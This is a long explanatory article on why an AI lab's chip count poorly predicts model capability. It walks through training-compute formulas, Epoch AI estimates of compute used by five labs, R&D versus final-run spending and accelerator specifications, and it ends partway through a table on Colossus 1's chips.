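# Chip counts and AI capability: why the hardware a lab owns says little about its models, and what tests of output show

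## What does a lab's chip count measure, and what lies between it and capability?

An AI lab's chip count is the number of accelerator chips (processors built for the arithmetic of AI models) that the lab or its parent company owns or rents. Companies announce these totals, and commentators often use them to judge which lab is ahead. But the count measures hardware, and a model's capability depends on that hardware only through a series of steps: how many chips are running, how many the lab may use, how many it gives to one model, how fast they work in practice, and how much capability the developers get from the arithmetic. Companies differ at every step, and outsiders usually see only the first.

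### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the model influences another. To turn a question into an answer, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. An accelerator chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, and most comparisons use Nvidia's H100 as the reference GPU. Google has its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium.

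Labs use these chips for training and inference. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into two main stages. Pre-training uses an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on more selective examples or rewarding good outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Every conversation with a chatbot uses inference, so a product with many users can keep many chips busy without improving the model.

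The unit of work for both jobs is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second, and the two abbreviations are often confused. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the H100's peak speed as close to 10^15 FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations per second, in the 16-bit number format common in training.

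Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training one model. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, describes the usual convention, which is to count the FLOP that went into the final version. Failed attempts and earlier experiments stay out of the sum. For a language model there is a simple estimate. Passing one token (a word or a fragment of one) through the model takes about two operations per weight. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many again. So

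training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

where "active" excludes any weights that the model skips for a given token. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights and some 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. One H100 running at its peak without a pause would need roughly 1,200 years for the job, which is why developers spread it over thousands of chips.

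As Bengio and colleagues note, "compute" can mean the hardware, its speed, or all the resources behind an AI system, including software and data centres. A claim that a company "has the most compute" may therefore be true of its data centres even if none of its models was trained with the most compute.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model may do better with more time or better tools. The number of users is not part of this definition. xAI (2026), which develops the Grok models, listed about 600 million monthly users across the Grok and X apps among its achievements of the previous year. Because X is a social network, its reach is weak evidence of how well Grok reasons. Spending is also an input, and its results have to be measured by testing the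 model.

### Why people count chips

Modern Nvidia GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI massively expands the world's largest AI supercomputer*, so a large order signals serious intent. The chips have also been scarce, and Fortune (2025) described big technology companies fighting to stockpile the most powerful ones after two years of short supply. A chip count is also a single number that anyone can compare, whereas labs keep their training methods secret.

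Companies encourage the comparison. In March 2024, Meta (2024) wrote, "To lead in developing AI means leading investments in hardware infrastructure." It said it aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, as part of a portfolio equal to "nearly 600,000 H100s". The second figure is in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a mixed fleet as a number of H100s by comparing the chips' rated peak speeds. In January 2026, xAI claimed a "decisive compute advantage" and said it had ended 2025 with more than one million H100 equivalents. League tables that list both companies' figures tend to obscure the fact that Meta's was a target, while xAI's was a claim about chips already in place.

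A better reason for the habit is that more training compute has generally made better models. Researchers call the regular relationships between training inputs and performance scaling laws. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting the next token. They also report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI split this growth into the number of chips, the length of training and the speed of each chip, and found that the number of chips accounted for about 40% of the growth among top-ten models and 48% among the top five. The analysis left out changes in how fully the chips were used. People who counted chips during those years were at least watching one of the main drivers of progress.

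The European Union's AI Act instead uses training compute, and presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues defend training compute as a proxy because it tracks capability and cost, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders could in principle verify it. These arguments concern the compute used for a particular model, so they apply to a company's chip total only to the extent that the chips were used for that model.

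### From a chip total to one model's training

For a run that holds a steady number of chips, the steps between the two fit into one multiplication:

training compute = chips owned or rented × share running × share the lab may use × share given to one run × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × seconds

Erben and colleagues use a shorter version, which multiplies the number of chips in the training run by their peak speed, the duration and the utilisation. The first four factors in the longer version break down the number of chips in the training run. Chip announcements don't give that number, though they seem to.

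The count includes chips "owned or rented" because some leading labs own few chips. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced access to up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud business. A table of owners would list those chips under Google. The share running is below one because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allows for weeks or months between delivery and operation. The share the lab may use matters most when the lab is part of a larger company, whose chips may also serve cloud customers, advertising systems or a search engine.

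The lab has to divide its remaining compute between inference, experiments and the training of several models, so the share given to one run can be small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with one million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. The lab's chip total would be the same if it put everything into one much larger run.

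Peak FLOP/s per chip depends on the type of chip and the number format. An H100e total already adjusts for chip type, so it should be multiplied by the H100's peak; using another chip's peak would count the difference twice. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the FLOP/s that the model's arithmetic requires at the speed achieved, divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other; Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. The last factor is the length of the run, usually two to four months for the most advanced models.

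So three quantities that often go by the same name sit at different points along the line. The number of chips a lab owns comes first, and may be close to zero for a lab that rents. The compute the lab uses comes after the third factor, once the chip count has been converted to a speed. The compute spent on training one model comes last.

Modest differences in the three shares and in MFU can reverse a large lead in chip count. In the invented example below, Company A has twice as many chips as Company B, of the same type, and both companies train for 90 days. Each of A's three shares is a fifth lower than B's, and so is its MFU.

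| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share running | 72% | 90% |
| Share the lab may use | 64% | 80% |
| Share given to one run | 20% | 25% |
| Chips in the run | 92,160 | 90,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| MFU | 32% | 40% |
| Seconds | 7.8 million | 7.8 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

Company A has twice as many chips as its rival but falls a fifth short of it on each of four factors, so its training compute is 2 × 0.8^4, or about 0.82, times the rival's. It ends up with 18% less compute than a company with half as many chips, although no figure in its column looks like a serious mistake.

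Outsiders also have to estimate these percentages. Suppose an observer makes the same best guess for both companies on each of five factors (the three shares, MFU and duration), and each guess is right to within a factor of 1.5 about two times in three. That margin is reasonable. When Erben and colleagues compared two ways of estimating training compute for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so if the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the typical error in the product of all five is √5 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.91 on that scale, or a factor of about 2.5. Comparing two companies involves ten uncertain factors, so the typical error in the ratio is a factor of about 3.6.

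On those assumptions, a company with twice its rival's chips would have the smaller training run about 29% of the time. With four times the chips, the figure falls to 14%, and with ten times, to 4%. The exact percentages depend on the invented inputs, but more generally, chip totals are useful for comparing very unequal companies and of rather little use for comparing close competitors.

Epoch AI does the same kind of sum with real evidence for the earlier part of the chain, up to the compute each lab uses. *AI Chip Users* (2026) draws many random values for each uncertain quantity, combines them, and reports the median with a range that covers 90% of the outcomes. Epoch AI acknowledges that "some guesswork" goes into the inputs. But some errors affect both sides of a comparison, as *AI Chip Owners* points out. If nobody knows exactly how many chips Nvidia has sold, the estimates for two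 of its customers may both be too high or both too low, so their order can be secure even though their ranges overlap.

### From training compute to capability

Capability depends on training compute and on compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better data, model designs and training methods all raise efficiency, so the compute needed for any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning on which models once needed about 34 billion weights to reach 80%. Specialised training on high-quality artificial examples later raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion weights from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Nobody could have predicted this gain from a chip count, though it was narrow, since small models still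 seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects.

A lab can also gain efficiency from someone else's hardware. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student's compute total need not include the compute used to train the teacher.

The chips a lab uses for inference also affect what its models can do. Bengio and colleagues write that advances over the past decade came largely from larger training runs. More recently, a growing share has come from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute. A lab with a large fleet and a modest training run can therefore still gain some capability by giving its model more inference compute, and a model's test score depends partly on how much of that compute the testers allow and pay for.

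## How much of the hardware a company owns does its AI lab use, and for what?

At the end of 2025, Google owned accelerator chips equivalent to about 4.98 million H100s. Google DeepMind, the division that develops its Gemini models, could use the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100s. OpenAI owned almost no chips but could use the equivalent of about 1.74 million. These are median estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which gives the inputs and calculations for five American labs. The inputs range from company disclosures to figures that are little better than guesses.

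### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from sales, which it puts at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) record revenue once they have delivered the hardware, but the buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips can then spend weeks in storage, in transit or in a half-finished data centre. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running by the end of 2025, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. On those assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of the AI computing power sold by then was not yet in use.

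That fraction is so large because sales were growing fast. If a fleet grows by a factor of g each year and every chip waits L quarters before it starts work, then

share running = g^(−L/4)

Google's fleet grew from about 1.36 million H100e to 4.98 million during 2025, a factor of 3.7. If new chips took one quarter to start running, 72% of the fleet would be running at the end of the year. If they took two quarters, 52% would be. For a company whose fleet grew by only 20% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave 96% running. For a given delay, the faster a company's fleet grows, the larger the share of it that is not yet running.

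There is little evidence on how long the installation delay is. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to "within weeks" by the end of that year. Early in 2025, overheating server racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's new GB200 chips for months. Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

Assuming the same delay for every chip is also a simplification. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a full year and the rest start immediately. If the fleet triples in that year, a uniform one-year delay implies that a third of it is running. The true share is 56%, because a third of the chips added that year are running too.

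Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That group doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of its members don't have a lab among the five that Epoch AI tracks. Those five labs together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the time. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation software, image and video generation, and robotics.

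### Google and Meta divide their fleets

For Google, the whole estimate fits on two lines:

DeepMind's compute = owned × share running × (cloud half × DeepMind's share of it + internal half × DeepMind's share of it)

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

The first two numbers give 3.42 million H100e in operation. The split into halves comes from Google's chief financial officer, who said the company expected about half of its computing capacity to go to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to outside customers, including Anthropic, but also most of the compute that serves Gemini to business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI reasons that serving Gemini's business customers took less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic used for inference, and so less than 1 million of the cloud half's 1.6 to 2 million H100e. DeepMind's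 share of that half was therefore probably below 50%.

DeepMind's share of the internal half is harder to estimate. Google has an advertising business about as large as Meta's, plus search, maps, translation and self-driving cars, all of which can use AI chips. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development (R&D) spending, and Google gets its compute far more cheaply because it uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud company a margin. If half of the budget line went on compute, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for R&D alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too high.

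The industry research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement. If half of the compute goes to the cloud business, SemiAnalysis's estimate would leave about a tenth of the total for consumer use of Gemini and everything else Google does internally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that DeepMind uses 57% of the internal half, with a 90% interval from 40% to 81%.

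The final interval for DeepMind runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e. If the inputs are independent, the widths of their ranges on a log scale imply that about 63% of the variance comes from the guess about DeepMind's share, 25% from the installation delay and 12% from Google's chip total (4.25 to 5.85 million). Even a brief statement from Google about how it allocates its chips would therefore narrow the estimate much more than a better count of them would.

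Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly four-fifths of it in Nvidia chips and the rest in AMD chips. About 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI attributes 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and adds some 90,000 that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies. The lab's estimated total is about 1 million, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.64 million.

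Most of the remainder goes to recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and advertisements each user sees. These are large AI models that support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them chips. In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes the recommenders. Capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI, however, so the recommenders may not get most of the AI chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the spending is on AI. The core business could then reach 51% of the total by combining the 30% unrelated to AI with only 21% for recommenders, which would be less than a third of the AI spending.

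The remaining evidence is remarks on a podcast that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025, and a SemiAnalysis estimate that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the AI division. Epoch AI calls its own range for the split "pretty rough" and its reasoning "vibe-sy". Its figure for Meta's lab is still more informative than Meta's chip total, because the total would be right for the lab only if the recommenders used none of the chips.

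Meta's figures for a year earlier show a large gap between the hardware a company owns and what it uses for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 603,000 H100e in Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, or 829,000 with AMD's included, so the company seems to have met its target of nearly 600,000. About 562,000 H100e were running, and Meta's AI researchers could use about 248,000, though that figure could be half or double. By then Meta had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its most advanced models. But the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s, or about 4% of what the company had owned at the end of 2024.

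### Labs that own almost nothing

OpenAI rents its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so there is no parent company's fleet to divide. It has published the total electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of Nvidia models as Nvidia's overall sales. An H100 draws about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power, and a GB200 draws 1,833 watts but is rated for about two and a half times as much computing. After allowing for other computing equipment, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 890 H100s per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

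The main doubt is whether OpenAI counted cooling and other losses in its gigawatts. If it did, the chips get less of the electricity than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance of this.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which at the going rental prices would have rented about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, almost the same as the power estimate. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly for specific dates, while annual spending has to be converted to a year-end rate.

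Rental prices can also vary enough to make chip counts estimated from spending unreliable. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid between $1.20 and $1.50 per H100e-hour in 2025. In 2026 Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Converting Google's payments into chips at Meta's 2025 price would overstate the number of chips by a factor of more than three.

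A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Because OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than its rival, Epoch AI widens the figure to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. On that basis, it estimates Anthropic's computing capacity at 1.19 million H100e, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

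Other evidence makes at least a million H100e plausible. Amazon's data centre campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by then, or 470,000 H100e. Anthropic probably also used most of a second campus in Mississippi, and it rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. But its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be only about 730,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's whole interval. The bill could still be consistent with that interval, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to take the lower half of the interval seriously.

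The two labs' totals also cover slightly different sets of chips. Cloud companies sell access to both labs' models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models there, so Epoch AI includes them, and they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its platform, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Leaving them out seems right for a comparison of labs, because OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research.

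### SpaceXAI and the Colossus lease

SpaceX acquired xAI, which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI. Most of the lab's chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation, for about 276,000 H100e. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, for another 278,000 H100e. These counts rest largely on company statements, and satellite images help date them. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips, and allows for a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's next 110,000 chips were already running. Its median estimate of the total is 635,000 H100e. Epoch AI's announcement of the project gives 615,000, but the difference is too small to affect the lab's rank.

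xAI's own claim of more than one million was much higher, since the top of Epoch AI's interval is 787,000. Even if all of Colossus 2's next group of chips is included, the total is only about 890,000. Perhaps xAI counted chips that it had received but not installed, or used a different conversion into H100s.

The table shows all five labs at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e.

| Lab | Owned by the lab or its parent | Running, of those owned | Used by the lab (median) | 90% interval |
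|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | – | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 3.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | – | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | at least 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Google owns by far the most AI hardware, followed by Meta and then SpaceX, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. But OpenAI uses the most, and Anthropic uses more than Meta. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the chance that OpenAI used more compute is only about 60%.

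The two rankings moved further apart in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, the parent company of one of its direct competitors. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's listing prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic badly needed chips. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reports, and demand across the industry had pushed up the price of GPU time by about 30% that year. SpaceX could give up Colossus 1 because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites Anthropic's prospectus to show that, after further agreements, the company had contracted by October for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute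 through 2029. The first agreement accounts for roughly $45 billion of that.

Moving the use of Colossus 1's roughly 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would not change a table of chip owners, since SpaceX still owns every chip. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, the move would raise the compute Anthropic uses from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's from 0.64 to 0.36 million. Anthropic would go from having about twice as much compute as SpaceXAI to having four times as much.

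SpaceX was also adding capacity, and by mid-2026 its two Memphis sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of this was available to SpaceX's own lab. That may be too high, because the calculation subtracts only Colossus 1, and Anthropic was also renting part of Colossus 2. From October, the 280,000 H100e that Google was renting from SpaceX also had to be subtracted. Google, the largest owner of AI chips in the world, was renting out its own chips to Anthropic at the same time.

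Ownership does give a company control over its chips. Either side can end the original SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take back Colossus 1 within a few months if it wanted the chips for Grok. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it with compute and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini reports that Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend on them less. Partners will find sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute under five-year contracts worth $125.2 billion. A ranking by ownership therefore gives some indication of who could claim the chips in a dispute, but it is a poor guide to who is training models on them this month.

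### Research, final runs and customers

A lab divides its compute between customers and R&D. Epoch AI, working from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, put the company's 2024 compute spending at about $6.8 billion, of which $1.8 billion, or 26%, went to inference. In 2025, as OpenAI's products grew, inference took about half.

Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. The inference figure is indirect, since it comes from reports of the company's revenue and profit margin. Anthropic's prospectus is a better source for the first half of 2026. The company's compute bill for that period was $8.9 billion, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The apparent fall in inference's share may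 be partly due to accounting, but Anthropic still put most of its compute into R&D while its revenue was growing very fast.

Two smaller Chinese developers devoted a much larger share of their compute spending to R&D. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year. Because they had so few customers to serve, they could use most of their chips to develop new models. A lab with a very popular chatbot needs more chips to serve its users, so it may need a larger fleet to keep its research going at the same pace.

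AI labs use less than half of their R&D compute for the final training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share these runs took at three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period of spending | Models counted, by release date | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
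| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The release dates lag the spending by one quarter because a company pays for a training run some months before it releases the model. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute:

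cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours at an MFU of 25%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu did not know the true MFU or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges, mostly 15–35% for MFU and $1.50–3.00 for the price.

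Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, than about the FLOP. It assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a log-scale midpoint of about $390 million. The central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs together is only about $480 million, so the 9.6% depends heavily on this one model. The $5 billion is also partly an assumption. Reports put OpenAI's research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two years, so it doubled the figure.

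The Chinese figures are also uncertain. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which could be anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models gives 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind them. The two sets of MiniMax figures also disagree, with $142 million of R&D compute for nine months in one and $141 million for twelve months in the other. If the nine-month figure is right, the full year's spending was higher and the share for final runs was lower. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that it owned or leased directly, so its share may also be a little too high.

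All of these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips that a researcher has reserved cost money even while a failed job waits to be restarted, whereas engineers work hard to keep a final run going without a pause. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If final runs got twice as many FLOP per dollar as the rest of R&D, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be 17.5% of its FLOP, and MiniMax's 22.6% would be 37%. For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's FLOP, they would have to get more than nine times as many FLOP per dollar as the rest of R&D, which is hard to believe. At MiniMax they would need 3.4 times as many, so the claim that final runs use a minority of FLOP is less secure there.

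These percentages also don't show what share of a lab's chips is working on one run at a given moment. A run that occupies a quarter of the chips for three months uses about 6% of the year's chip time, so a lab can commit a large part of its fleet to one model for a few months and still use most of its annual compute budget for other things.

### What the experiments buy

By these estimates, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. Some of that R&D money paid for models the company never released, and some paid for generating artificial training data. Much of the rest went to experiments. A full-size run is too expensive to repeat, so developers first train smaller models to learn which ideas work and whether they keep working as the models get bigger. The results improve compute efficiency, and a lab can reuse them in later models.

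Experiments need ideas as well as chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling R&D compute alone raises the rate by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. A report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that AI itself had caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the growth in Anthropic's R&D compute caused much of the acceleration, and puts AI's share below half. The exponents are one researcher's choice, but Tadepalli says that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

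If this is roughly right, the compute that a lab uses for R&D should help to predict its models' capability even when the final runs are the same size. The advantage may not last, because other labs can learn from the results without running the experiments themselves. They can read published papers, train on the outputs of a leading model, or find out that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore reasoned that companies behind the frontier should be able to use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

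Better data would have to come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. In one week of July 2026, R&D driven by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, especially for a lab whose needs change whenever a large run starts or ends. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, even an accurate breakdown will soon be out of date.

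## Why can two fleets with the same number of chips differ in power?

A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, does about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100 and has more than twice the memory. A company with 100,000 GB200s therefore has a far more powerful fleet than one with 100,000 H100s. Counting in H100 equivalents corrects for the difference in arithmetic speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips. These can matter more than arithmetic speed, especially when the chips are running finished models.

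### Speed, memory and links

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. On chips that support the smaller format, going from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, usually doubles the operations per second and halves the data to move. Using fewer bits also means coarser rounding, which can make a model less accurate, though the loss can be small. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model whose weights are public, scored only slightly better at 8 bits than at 4. But they used an easy mathematics test, which may hide bigger differences.

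Memory size limits how much of a model a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how fast the weights reach the circuits that do the arithmetic. A large model has to be spread over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. Nvidia connects the chips within a group by very fast links and the groups by a slower network. In an H100 server, each of the eight chips can send 450 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the others, but only 50 GB/s to chips in other servers. A GB200 system puts 72 chips in one group, and each can send 900 GB/s to the others.

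The table uses SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and, for Google's newest chip, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Speeds are in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips in a group | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 8 | 1.0 |
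| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 8 | 72 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 | 8 | 72 | 2.5 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,516 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 206 | 7.4 | 9,216 | 2.3 |

Google's groups, which it calls pods, use a different kind of network, so their size is not directly comparable with Nvidia's.

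Other sources may list some of these numbers at double the values here. Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits because it assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications. The table gives "dense" speeds, without that shortcut. Dense speeds are more realistic for comparisons. Using sparsity meant cutting weights out of a model and retraining it, and *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody did. Dividing a GB200's dense speed by an H100's sparse speed would make the newer chip look only 1.3 times as fast. Nvidia also counts link speed in both directions, so its page gives 900 GB/s for the H100.

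### Converting a mixed fleet

Epoch AI converts each type of chip separately and adds up the results:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × dense 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)

If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. By this formula, a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

The Memphis data centre that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic is a good worked example, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives its mix of chips.

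| Chip | Number | 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | 1.00 | 150,000 |
| H200 | 50,000 | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| GB200 | 30,000 | 2.53 | 75,800 |
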